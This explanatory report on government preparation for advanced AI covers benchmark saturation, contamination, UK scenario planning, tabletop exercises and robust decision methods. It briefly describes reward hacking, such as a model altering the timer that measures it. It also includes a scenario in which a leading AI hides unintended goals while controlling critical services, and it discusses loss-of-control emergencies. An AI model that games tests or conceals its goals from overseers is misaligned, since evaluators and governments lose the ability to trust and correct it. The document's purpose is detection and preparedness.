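A test stops being useful when the best systems pass nearly all of it. METR (2026) added longer tasks to its test set in January, but warned in a progress report that the enlarged set was already "nearly saturated". In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It later published an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol but said the result was not robust.

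METR has few long tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. If a model passes most of them, the fitted curve depends heavily on a handful of results. A model's failures on very easy tasks can also distort its horizon. METR tried counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The extra successes made the curve steeper, which lowered the model's 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to nine.

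Other tests have lost their usefulness just as quickly. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent 14 months later. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch, which runs the test, corrected many faulty problems in between and cut the set from 50 to 43. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles intended to prevent AI from relying on memory, the best systems scored in single digits when it came out in spring 2025. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85 percent, according to Sarma and colleagues.

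A planning body should start work on the next test while the current one is still difficult. It should also run both tests on several of the same models, as METR did with 14 models when it changed its tasks. Otherwise, it will not know whether a jump in scores came from better models or from the new questions.

### Contamination, cheating and conflicts of interest

High scores can also be misleading. *Contamination* happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Researchers hid some of the multiple-choice options in MMLU, an older test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and asked GPT-4 to fill them in. It did so correctly 57 percent of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data.

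However, a lower score on private questions does not prove contamination. Most of the drop that METR found for Claude Opus 4.6 came from a few public tasks about improving the performance of AI programs, which the model was especially good at. Anthropic said it had not trained on METR's public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the tasks behind the drop.

Models can also cheat during a test by getting a passing score without doing the intended work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a model that has to make a program faster might change the clock that measures it. METR searches for suspicious attempts with keywords and other AI models, and then several people review them. Counting a cheating attempt as a success makes the model look too capable, but counting it as a failure may underestimate a model that could have done the work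 honestly.

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced o3's results. OpenAI also makes GPT-6 Astra, the model with the 97.6 percent score. This doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access, but a government would have more reason to trust a test that OpenAI had neither paid for nor seen.

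Companies can also choose which model to submit. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking based on users' preferences, but released a substantially different version. Sarma and colleagues add that independent testers often get much lower scores than developers report, partly because developers use unusual prompts.

### What a government must obtain for itself

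A government needs its own private tests, which it should keep on secure computers and add to regularly. The tests should cover tasks that matter to its work, such as remembering a claimant's history. Officials should leave some questions unused so they can later check whether scores on the others have risen suspiciously fast.

Timing people on tasks is slow and expensive. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Suppose a government wants 30 new tasks that each take a person a working month (167 hours), and pays three people £60 an hour to attempt each one (invented figures). The bill would be 30 × 3 × 167 × £60, or about £900,000. Officials could detect a large change with a few tasks of that length, but they could not establish that an AI system is highly reliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks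 in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

The government also needs access to models before release, which its testing institute could negotiate if the law does not already guarantee it. METR's public measurements are not a substitute. METR says its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May the tracker still lacked time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. A full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, so access the day before a launch would be of little use.

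Finally, officials need the companies' records on research automation. Sarma and colleagues think companies are best placed to collect this information but may not want to share it with competitors or regulators. A government could ask every company to use the same categories and report how much work AI completed, how many hours people spent directing AI and checking its work, and how often they redid that work. Independent researchers could then review 100 randomly chosen tasks at a company for the government. If AI had led 26 of them, the true share would probably be between about 17 and 35 percent. That is too imprecise to detect a small monthly change, but it would show whether the company's claim is roughly right.

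### When ability rises faster than economic effects

Even an accurate measure of ability can be a poor guide to economic change. Malo and colleagues compared the rapid growth in coding horizons with what organisations were buying. They found that purchased software took a larger share of American investment and that, on the measure they tracked, the number of commercial programs people installed also grew. One might expect the opposite if AI made it easy for companies to write their own software.

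A McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses found a possible early sign of change. In it, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with AI. The survey doesn't show how much money this involved or whether the replacements worked well.

More code has not led to a similar increase in finished software either. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

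One explanation is that organisations are still learning to check, maintain and connect software that AI writes, in which case the economic effects will grow later. Another is that the tests overstate how useful AI is in ordinary work, so the effects may stay smaller than the horizons suggest. Both are probably true to some extent, and extending the trend in horizons cannot show how much each contributes.

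Officials can learn more by timing the work in their own departments. Suppose a benefits decision used to take an officer 60 minutes. AI now drafts it in two minutes, but the officer spends 40 minutes checking and correcting the draft, so the department saves 18 minutes, or 30 percent. If a new model doubles the time horizon but the officer still needs 40 minutes to check its work, the saving will hardly change.

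## Building scenarios and rehearsing them

Ministers can learn from forecasts and measurements roughly how fast AI is improving, but not whether their departments' plans would cope with the results. Officials can test those plans against several written scenarios, then rehearse the hardest decisions with the people who would have to make them.

### How Britain built its five futures

The Government Office for Science, or GO-Science, has published two editions of its AI scenarios for 2030, with enough detail for other governments to copy the method. More than 70 experts contributed to the first, which the office built in four steps:

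1. It chose five matters that were both important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. These were what AI could do, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate.
2. It described two plausible but extreme outcomes for each in 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
3. It compared every outcome with the others and removed combinations that could not sensibly occur together. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.
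4. It wrote each of the five up as a full story.

In *morphological analysis*, experts compare outcomes in pairs and rule out those that they think can't occur together. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each make 40 pairs to check. Suppose the experts rule out one pair, such as AI that barely improves but runs most of the economy. This removes 8 of the 32 possible combinations, because the other three uncertainties could still go either way. One mistaken judgement can wrongly exclude a quarter of the combinations, so a planning body should publish the pairs it rules out.

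For the second edition, published in June 2026, the office made job displacement a sixth uncertainty. It had previously treated job losses as part of adoption, but a company can use AI heavily without dismissing anyone. The office also rewrote all five stories, merged two earlier futures about dangerous advanced AI into one, and added a more hopeful future for balance. It scored each future from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

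| Future | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores cover only what the office considers plausible by 2030. Even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's, and a 5 for security still allows for some malicious use. Adding up a row would be meaningless, because a high score is good for security but bad for displacement.

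In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 as developers run short of computing power and suitable data. Firms adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted electricity, and most job losses are among junior staff. A fall in the AI market holds back British growth for a while but doesn't cause a recession.

AI progresses just as slowly in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download and modify nearly match the best private ones. Small businesses benefit from cheap AI, and so do criminals, whose attacks generally outpace defences. China becomes the main AI supplier outside the United States and Europe.

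In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most tasks that a remote employee can. People still supervise most of the work, partly because of law and custom and partly because computing power is scarce. New jobs appear, unemployment stays stable, and allied countries agree on safety standards.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI of the same ability is available from 2029, but firms use it mainly to replace staff. Two American companies dominate the market, and much of the profit leaves Britain. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and the fall in their spending cancels out almost all the growth AI would otherwise have brought.

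In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029, after developers automate AI research. The United States and China race each other and neglect safety. The leading AI system controls critical services while hiding goals its developers did not intend. The economy grows quickly, but asset owners receive most of the gains.

An employment minister can learn most by comparing the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. AI has the same abilities in both, yet unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other. The difference comes from who controls AI and how employers use it, which a government may be able to influence.

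None of the five futures describes AI that stops improving. Nor do they cover very capable AI that sees little use, though the office acknowledges this might happen. The office replaced the lowest future in the first edition, "AI Disappoints", with Slow Burn because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. A department that wants to give sceptics a fair hearing should add a future in which AI stalls. The stories also end in 2030, with only a few paragraphs on the following decade, so the department would need to extend them for long-term decisions such as those about power lines.

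### Why the stories leave out British policy

The office left UK government policy out of every scenario so that officials could add a policy and see what difference it made. If Transformation Economy already included a large retraining programme, officials couldn't use it to test whether Britain needed one. Other governments do act in the scenarios. In Take-Off, for example, leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government.

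Scenarios that assume no new government action are likely to be harsher than the real future. The first edition of GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) deliberately included no largely favourable future, because most of the experts consulted thought governments would have to act to secure the benefits of AI. GO-Science also said it was implausible that the UK government would do nothing before 2030. Officials should therefore use the scenarios to test plans, not to predict where present policy leads.

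### A retraining fund in five futures

Suppose a government raises £600 million a year from a payroll levy to buy courses for people who have lost office jobs. At £6,000 a course, it can pay for 100,000 places a year. The UK scenarios don't include estimates of how many people would apply, so the government has to make its own. The figures for this fund are invented.

| Future | Applicants a year | Where the fund breaks |
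|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 40,000 | Firms cut hiring more than they cut staff, and people who never got a first job do not qualify |
| Open Frontier | 150,000 | Places run out, and most people who find work take a pay cut that the fund does nothing about |
| Augmented Growth | 80,000 | Most office jobs change, but people who still have one cannot use the fund |
| Transformation Economy | 600,000 | Levy income falls as applications surge, and many of the jobs people train for have gone |
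| Take-Off | 900,000 | AI does almost all office work, and a levy on wages misses the income that now goes to owners |

If payrolls fall by 10 percent in the Transformation Economy scenario, the levy raises £540 million and pays for 90,000 places, enough for 15 percent of applicants. If half of those who finish a course find work, the fund has helped 45,000 people into jobs at a cost of £12,000 each. If 80 percent found work in the Slow Burn scenario, each job would cost £7,500.

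The fund fails in a different way in each future, but some changes would help in more than one. Opening it to people who have not been made redundant would help in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth. Courses in care or construction would help in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, where new jobs tend to need physical skill or human contact. In those two futures, the fund would also need a source of money other than wages. The Government Office for Science advises officials to look for changes that recur across futures and to separate those they can make themselves from those that depend on others. The department could write the new courses itself, but it would need the Treasury's agreement to replace the levy.

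Even a well-designed fund would leave many people without work in the last two futures. The department would then need another policy, such as longer income support. Rehearsing the scenarios in a meeting lets officials discover that need before 2029.

Departments can also rewrite the futures for their own field. Britain's health department did this by interviewing clinicians, regulators, academics and AI specialists about how each future would affect patients, staff and care services. It turned the question of global cooperation into whether Britain would build its own AI or buy it from abroad. It kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, reasoning that advanced AI would exist and the real question was how the country would use it. This saved work but left the department unable to test what happens if AI improves slowly. A hospital that trained fewer radiologists because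 it expected AI to read the scans would be short of staff in Slow Burn.

### Other ways to divide up the future

In a 2023 article for the International Monetary Fund, the economist Anton Korinek described three scenarios that differ mainly in when AGI arrives. In the first, AI raises productivity without reaching AGI. AGI arrives within 20 years in the second and within five in the third, and in both cases wages eventually collapse because machines can do the work more cheaply. Of the sets of scenarios discussed here, this one is the best for checking whether a policy would be ready in time. A benefits system that takes six years to replace would be ready with 14 years to spare in the 20-year scenario and a year late in the five-year one. The scenarios are less useful to a security ministry, which also needs to know who controls the AI.

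In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used morphological analysis and expert consultation to write five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The scenarios are detailed stories with dates, which may hold the attention of a minister who would not study a table of scores. The Centre describes the work as a transparent record of how its team combined methods and judgement, and does not claim that others could repeat it exactly.

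Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey examined risks from advanced AI in a 2023 morphological study. They broke the future into many separate conditions and surveyed experts in government and industry on how likely and how harmful each was. The experts were less certain about a single powerful AI agent than about a world of many interacting ones. Risk analysts can use a study like this to find dangerous combinations of conditions that a handful of scenarios would miss. It would be hard to use in a workshop because participants can't discuss so many combinations in a day.

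Two other sets of scenarios have narrower purposes. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes four ways AI itself might advance or slow down, which officials can use as a starting point for studying its effects. A RAND newsletter describes eight scenarios about AGI and world power that would suit a foreign ministry. In one, centralised AGI development strengthens the United States, and in another, decentralised development strengthens its rivals, especially China.

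### Rehearsing a decision

An exercise makes officials say who should take charge, a question they can leave open when they only read a scenario. The players should be the people who would make the real decisions, or their deputies, with a few technical experts to answer questions. Organisers describe an opening situation and then add *injects*, new pieces of information that force the players to reconsider. Observers record what the players decide, how long they take, what they ask for but cannot get, and which legal powers they lack.

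A two-hour exercise for the retraining fund might run like this:

| Minute | Inject | What observers record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three insurers announce that they will replace 40,000 office staff within a year | Which department takes charge |
| 30 | Applications triple and the fund's website fails | How players decide who gets a place first |
| 60 | The Treasury expects levy income to fall by 10 percent | Whether anyone has the power to move money from elsewhere |
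| 90 | A newspaper claims that the insurers' AI makes serious mistakes and they may rehire staff | Whether players change the plan before checking the claim |

The organisers can find injects by asking three questions that the Government Office for Science suggests. What if a policy we expect to work fails? What if a trend we expect to continue stops? What if something we do not expect happens?

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office organised a one-day exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports that about 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives. They received a background paper beforehand and spoke on condition that nobody would reveal who had said what.

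The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gave 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. They chose five:

- AI stalls at about its present level.
- AI advances but falls short of AGI, and people can mostly control it.
- Several companies or states each control a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
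- A single company or state controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody can control a superintelligence.

The main finding was that governments must prepare for all these futures, including those in which AGI or superintelligence arrives within five years. Participants also recommended limits on AI that could help terrorists cause mass harm, stronger checks on the people who run AI companies, and international agreements to reduce the risk of war. One proposal was to prevent anyone from building AGI until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable.

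The choice of futures probably influenced these findings. Three of the five involve superintelligence by 2030, because the organisers wanted to examine extreme cases that governments tend to neglect. They also left out a future in which AI stays near human level, because they expect AGI to lead to superintelligence almost immediately. People who spend a day discussing superintelligence are likely to conclude that governments should prepare for it. The exercise shows how governments might prepare, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is near.

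RAND's exercises are shorter, and it repeats them with different groups. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players each time. The players act as the senior committee of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the President's National Security Advisor. They work out what the crisis means for the country, discuss options from their staff and recommend one to the President.

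*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) is the first report on the series. In the scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it already has AGI and asks the US government for immediate support. Girven reports that even experienced policymakers struggled in the six runs. Players repeatedly needed a credible way to check technical claims, a standard way to deal with AI companies, quick analysis of threats and the ability to act at short notice. A government with a written definition of AGI and its own testers would at least know how to begin checking the company's claim.

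Other scenarios in the series test different parts of government. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants, including senior officials and specialists, responded to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about a robot insurgency.

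Running the same game with several groups makes the findings more reliable. If one group cannot decide whom to call at an AI company, its members may be inexperienced, but if six groups have the same trouble, the government probably lacks a procedure. Even so, players in a two-hour game risk nothing by being bold, and they cannot discover problems that take months to develop, such as a benefits office losing its experienced staff.

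### How scenarios mislead

People tend to choose a comfortable middle scenario. Augmented Growth is third of the five British futures and the most pleasant, so a department could easily adopt it as the expected case and treat the rest as unlikely extremes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Business as usual AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* says that many European policymakers still assume little will change. Organisers can make it harder to settle on the middle by using an even number of futures, as the OECD does, or by starting each workshop with the futures at either end.

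Detailed stories can also seem more likely than they are. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI*, accountants rely on AI tools every day by late 2025. Details like this help readers picture the future, but each one makes the whole story less likely. If a story contains six independent details and each has a 70 percent chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. Readers may also reject a useful scenario because one small prediction was wrong.

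Some scenarios don't give officials specific tasks. The British stories leave out policy on purpose, so a department that reads them still has to work out how it would respond. The Canadian set does suggest responses, but its summary calls for "international cooperation" in all three superintelligence futures without specifying which officials should contact whom. Every workshop should end with a list of tasks, each with a named person, a date and any legal power that person still needs. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues goes further by rating what governments need to be able to do in each scenario.

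### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its five futures as outside the scope of its work. One good reason to leave it out is that the futures overlap. The office expects the real future to combine parts of several or to move from one to another. The five also don't cover every possibility, so officials cannot simply divide 100 percent among them.

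Critics of assigning probabilities to scenarios also doubt that the numbers would be reliable. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*, a paper written alongside the first edition, calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". It argues that forecasts often draw on too narrow a group of experts and may leave out laws, public attitudes and what people could achieve by combining AI systems. Probabilities could also lead a busy minister to read only a scenario labelled 45 percent likely and skip one labelled 5 percent.

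Supporters of attaching probabilities to scenarios answer that people will judge the likelihood anyway. Climate scientists had this argument in 2001, after the UN's climate panel published emissions scenarios without probabilities. Stephen Schneider objected that readers would supply their own, often with less knowledge than the people who wrote the scenarios. Two of the scenarios' developers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that future emissions depend on human choices, and that nobody can assign probabilities to those choices as scientists do to natural processes.

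Schneider's point applies to AI too. Britain's health department judged likelihood when it dropped the two slow futures, but it did not have to state a number that others could challenge. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall unlikely, and argue that governments should prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years even if the chance is only 5 percent. A government probably could not divide a limited budget among several futures without judging how likely they are.

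A sensible compromise is to assign probabilities to specific events but not to whole scenarios. *AI Pathways*, another set of scenarios, does this by turning milestones from each scenario into Metaculus questions that stay open until 2030. A British department could ask its forecasting panel how likely unemployment among office workers is to double by 2029. That event is precise enough to score forecasts against, and it could happen in both the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios.

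Officials can also work out how likely an event must be for a policy to be worth its cost. Suppose it costs £20 million to prepare an emergency income scheme, and having it ready would save £500 million if mass redundancies came. Ignoring any other benefits, preparing it is worthwhile if the chance of mass redundancies is above 20 ÷ 500, or 4 percent. A minister who puts the chance at 10 percent and one who puts it at 40 percent should both approve the scheme. If it cost £100 million to prepare, the break-even chance would be 20 percent and the ministers would disagree, so a better forecast would be worth paying for.

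## Choosing policies that hold across arrival dates

Scenarios and exercises give a government a list of weaknesses and more possible remedies than it can pay for. Because officials don't know when AGI will arrive, they can't pick the best remedies for that date, but they can look for a *robust policy*, one that works acceptably in many futures even if it may not be the best in any of them.

### Why ranking by likelihood fails

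Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register when COVID-19 arrived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, accepts that influenza was the greatest pandemic risk and still is. Officials went wrong by planning for a single influenza scenario and assuming that this would prepare the country for any other pandemic.

In the 2019 assessment, the worst case that officials thought it reasonable to plan for was 820,000 deaths from an influenza pandemic, but only 200 from an outbreak of another new infectious disease. Scientific advisers had called such an outbreak likely, but warned that they could say nothing more about its likelihood or impact. Officials based their scenario for it on SARS, which had infected relatively few people in 2002 and 2003. The figures implied that only influenza could cause a pandemic, so departments gave too little thought to what they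 would need to trace and contain a different disease.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that her team did not have the capacity to plan for several pandemics. A separate plan for each possible disease would have been expensive, but officials can also use several scenarios to find out which preparations would help in most of them. The inquiry concluded that a coronavirus pandemic had been foreseeable, and its *Report and Recommendations In Brief* includes a new approach to assessing a wider range of risks.

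AGI is even harder to rank than a pandemic. Suppose officials think an AI disaster would do £500 billion of damage. If one expert puts the yearly chance at 1 percent, the expected loss is £5 billion a year. If another says 0.01 percent, it is £50 million. The same disaster could come near the top of the register or near the bottom, depending on which expert the officials asked.

The Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government in 2021 not to use likelihood as the main reason to prepare for one risk over another, and the inquiry agreed. But a government with a limited budget can't ignore likelihood altogether, so officials first need to find out which decisions depend on it.

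### Robust decision making, step by step

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) proposed a way to do this called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails, so they don't have to agree on a forecast first. *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) is a handbook that brings this method together with related ones.

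1. **List the options.** Officials write down the policies they could adopt, the uncertainties they can't control and the measures of success. They also describe how these are connected, such as how job losses turn into benefit claims.
2. **Run each option through many futures.** Lempert and colleagues suggest hundreds to millions, using a computer. They would rather include a few impossible futures, which analysts can remove later, than leave out one that matters.
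3. **Find where each option fails.** Analysts look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. **Revise the options and run them again.** They repeat this until the remaining weaknesses are ones the government is willing to accept.

A department could try a small version on a spreadsheet. Five arrival dates for AGI, four speeds of adoption by firms and three levels of job loss make 60 possible futures. Suppose the present benefits system fails in 12 of them, all with one of the two earliest arrival dates and one of the two fastest adoption speeds. Officials would then know that an early arrival is a problem for this system only if adoption is also fast.

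*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a larger case, a 25-year plan written by a Southern California water agency in 2005 that did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan against 200 possible futures and counted it as failing in any where the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

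The plan failed only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, the share of rain reaching underground stores fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

The researchers then kept the plan's first steps but added a check every five years and further action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. This reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which failed in 25.

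These results come from a computer model, so they do not prove that the plan will work. The method is also harder to apply to AGI, because nobody has a trusted model of how AGI would affect employment or security. Analysts can vary the uncertain relationships in a model as well as its numbers, but if they leave out an important relationship, a policy may look more robust than it is.

The method can also expose an unreasonable assumption. In 2007 the US Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that without it, a future Congress would give nothing to owners of uninsured buildings after an attack. RAND varied this and 16 other assumptions, and found that the guarantee would save money at almost any other level of compensation.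 Congress renewed it, and RAND says its analysis contributed to the debate.

A finance ministry could make the same mistake with AGI. If it compares the cost of an income scheme with a future in which laid-off workers get nothing, the scheme will look expensive. But a government facing mass redundancies would probably pay them something anyway, and might pay more if it had to improvise.

### Three policies and three arrival dates

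Suppose a government can wait, build capacity at a moderate pace, or start a crash programme that does everything at once. The invented costs below, in billions of pounds, include what the government spends and the harm it fails to prevent.

| Policy | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Build capacity | 50 | 12 | 8 |
| Crash programme | 30 | 25 | 25 |

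No policy is cheapest on every date, so officials can compare their regrets. *Regret* is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future:

regret = cost of the policy − lowest cost any policy achieves in that future

If AGI arrives in 2028, the crash programme is cheapest at 30, so waiting has a regret of 100 − 30 = 70.

| Policy | Regret in 2028 | Regret in 2035 | Regret in 2050 | Largest regret |
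|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 18 | 0 | 70 |
| Build capacity | 20 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Crash programme | 0 | 13 | 25 | 25 |

Building capacity has the smallest worst-case regret, although it is the best policy only if AGI arrives in 2035. If AGI never arrives, waiting still costs nothing, while building capacity may cost more than 8 because the staff still have to be paid. Even then, building capacity has the smallest worst-case regret as long as its cost stays below 25.

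Officials can then ask how much the choice depends on probability. To keep the sum simple, suppose that only 2028 and 2050 are possible, and call the chance of 2028 *p*. The expected costs are:

- waiting: 100p
- building capacity: 50p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 42p
- the crash programme: 30p + 25(1 − p) = 25 + 5p

Building capacity costs less than waiting when p is above 8 ÷ 58, or about 14 percent, and less than the crash programme when p is below 17 ÷ 37, or about 46 percent. A minister who puts p at 20 percent and one who puts it at 40 percent should therefore both choose to build capacity, and they don't need to agree on the forecast first.

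People whose forecasts are further apart would still disagree. Suppose five advisers put the chance of arrival in 2028 at 5, 10, 30, 50 and 80 percent. To minimise expected cost, the first two would wait, the third would build capacity, and the last two would want a crash programme. But the other four would all rank building capacity second, which makes it a natural compromise.

The result is sensitive to the costs. If building capacity costs 60 instead of 50 when AGI arrives in 2028, its maximum regret rises to 30, and the crash programme has the smallest maximum regret. The ranking changes once the cost passes 55, only 10 percent above the original figure, and no government could estimate the cost that accurately. Even at 60, building capacity would have the lowest expected cost if the chance of AGI arriving in 2028 were between about 17 and 36 percent.

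Adding an option can change which policy has the smallest largest regret, even if the new option is not chosen. Suppose someone proposes a national ban on advanced AI, which would cost 20 if AGI arrived in 2028 and 60 on the other two dates. The ban would not be chosen, because its largest regret is 60. But it lowers the best achievable cost in 2028 from 30 to 20, which raises the regret of building capacity to 30. The crash programme's largest regret is still 25, so it becomes the preferred policy. Officials should check whether their choice changes when they add or remove an option.

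Lempert and colleagues acknowledge other faults in choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. A view held by one person can count as much as one held by a hundred, and participants can influence the result by misrepresenting their beliefs. The rule can also give too much importance to unlikely disasters. If the chance of 2028 were only 1 percent, waiting would have an expected cost of 1 and building capacity about 8.4, but the rule would still favour building capacity.

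They therefore look for policies with small regrets across many futures, judged by several people's values, and report the futures in which the chosen policy does badly. A finance minister and a civil liberties group would probably put different figures in the cost table, so officials should repeat the calculation with each set. Robustness does not suit everyone. An entrepreneur may accept a high risk of failure for a small chance of great wealth, but a government deciding how to pay benefits usually has more reason to avoid the worst outcomes.

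### Testing assumptions and keeping options open

A department that already has a plan can use *assumption-based planning*, which RAND researchers developed with the US Army. Officials list the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were wrong, and pick out those that could become wrong during the plan's lifetime. For each of these they look for three things:

- a *shaping action*, which makes the assumption more likely to hold
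- a *hedging action*, which limits the damage if it does not
- a *signpost*, which warns them that it is failing

For example, a benefits department may assume that most laid-off office workers will find a job within six months. It could shape the outcome by paying firms to retrain staff instead of dismissing them. As a hedge, it could draft a law that extends benefits to 18 months. Its signpost would be the share of claimants still out of work after six months, and it would have to decide in advance what share would prompt it to act.

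Governments can also spend a small amount now to keep open the option of a larger investment later. Lempert and colleagues point to *real options analysis*, in which firms value flexible investments much as investors value stock options. Suppose the permits and land for a new power line take five years and £15 million to obtain, and construction then takes two years and £300 million. If the government obtains the permits and land now and finds in 2031 that it needs the line, it can finish by 2033 instead of 2038.

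If each year without the line would cost the economy £40 million, having the permits would save £200 million. They are worth buying if the chance of needing the line that early is above 15 ÷ 200, or 7.5 percent. The government can postpone the £300 million decision until it knows more. The calculation holds only if the permits are still valid in 2031, so officials would need to check the expiry dates.

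Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive so that they can leave a hard choice to someone else, and add that refusing to change a policy can win concessions. For instance, an AI company may invest more in safety if it believes that the government will not relax a rule.

### Rating what a government must be able to do

In their August 2026 pilot, Mengesha and colleagues asked which government capabilities would be useful across many AI emergencies. They covered loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each of these four classes, they chose three yes-or-no features, which give eight combinations. The cyber scenarios, for example, vary in whether someone intends the harm, whether a few people or many have access to the AI, and whether it acts without human approval. Eight scenarios in each class would make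 32, but the paper gives totals of 28 and 29 in different places.

Each capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. The raters first answered three yes-or-no questions, or gates:

- Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then scored effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3, writing down their reasons before their scores. The gates prevent a high score in one area from hiding a failure in another. For instance, a legal power to shut down a data centre might be highly effective, but it would not help in an emergency if passing the law took six months.

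The researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities and judged that a government would usually have to prepare all but one of them in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13, and the researchers think a gap in any of those could make the response fail. The gaps were smaller for biological and cyber threats because governments already have organisations that deal with them.

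They then compared five rules for setting priorities. One, which they call "no-regret", counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least partly effective and does no severe harm. This is a looser standard than zero regret. Four of the five rules gave similar rankings, so the researchers think a government might be able to act before ministers agree on how much risk to accept.

The fifth rule counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions, which ranked near the top under the other rules, met this standard in only 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a model in use met it in 32 percent. Under the other four rules, a capability counts even if it is only partly effective, which probably explains some of their agreement. A government that wanted to stop a crisis, and not just manage it better, could rank the capabilities differently.

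The researchers list several limits besides the small number of ratings:

- They assigned the ratings themselves because they lacked the time for a large expert panel.
- The ratings partly reflect what the raters already believed, especially about powers no government has ever used.
- Another team might have chosen different threats and features.
- Leaving out probabilities does not make the result neutral, because adding more scenarios of one type gives that type more influence.
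- The ratings give an order of priority but do not show how much to spend, which capabilities a particular country already has, or when to invest in those that can wait.

The researchers also checked their scenarios against the British government's five futures for 2030. Every scenario could occur in at least two of them, but as a set they fit the Take-Off future much better than Slow Burn. The pilot therefore helps more with deciding how to prepare for severe AI emergencies than with deciding how much to prepare if AI improves slowly.

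### Does preparing too early cost less than preparing too late?

People who favour early preparation often argue that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. In the worked example, this is true of building capacity. A government that builds capacity spends 8 more than it needed to if AGI arrives in 2050, while one that waits loses 70 more than it needed to if AGI arrives in 2028.

Sarma and colleagues suggest one reason the argument is so persuasive. If AI causes a disaster, everyone can see that the government failed to prepare. The costs of preparing too early are easier to overlook because they are spread over many people and years.

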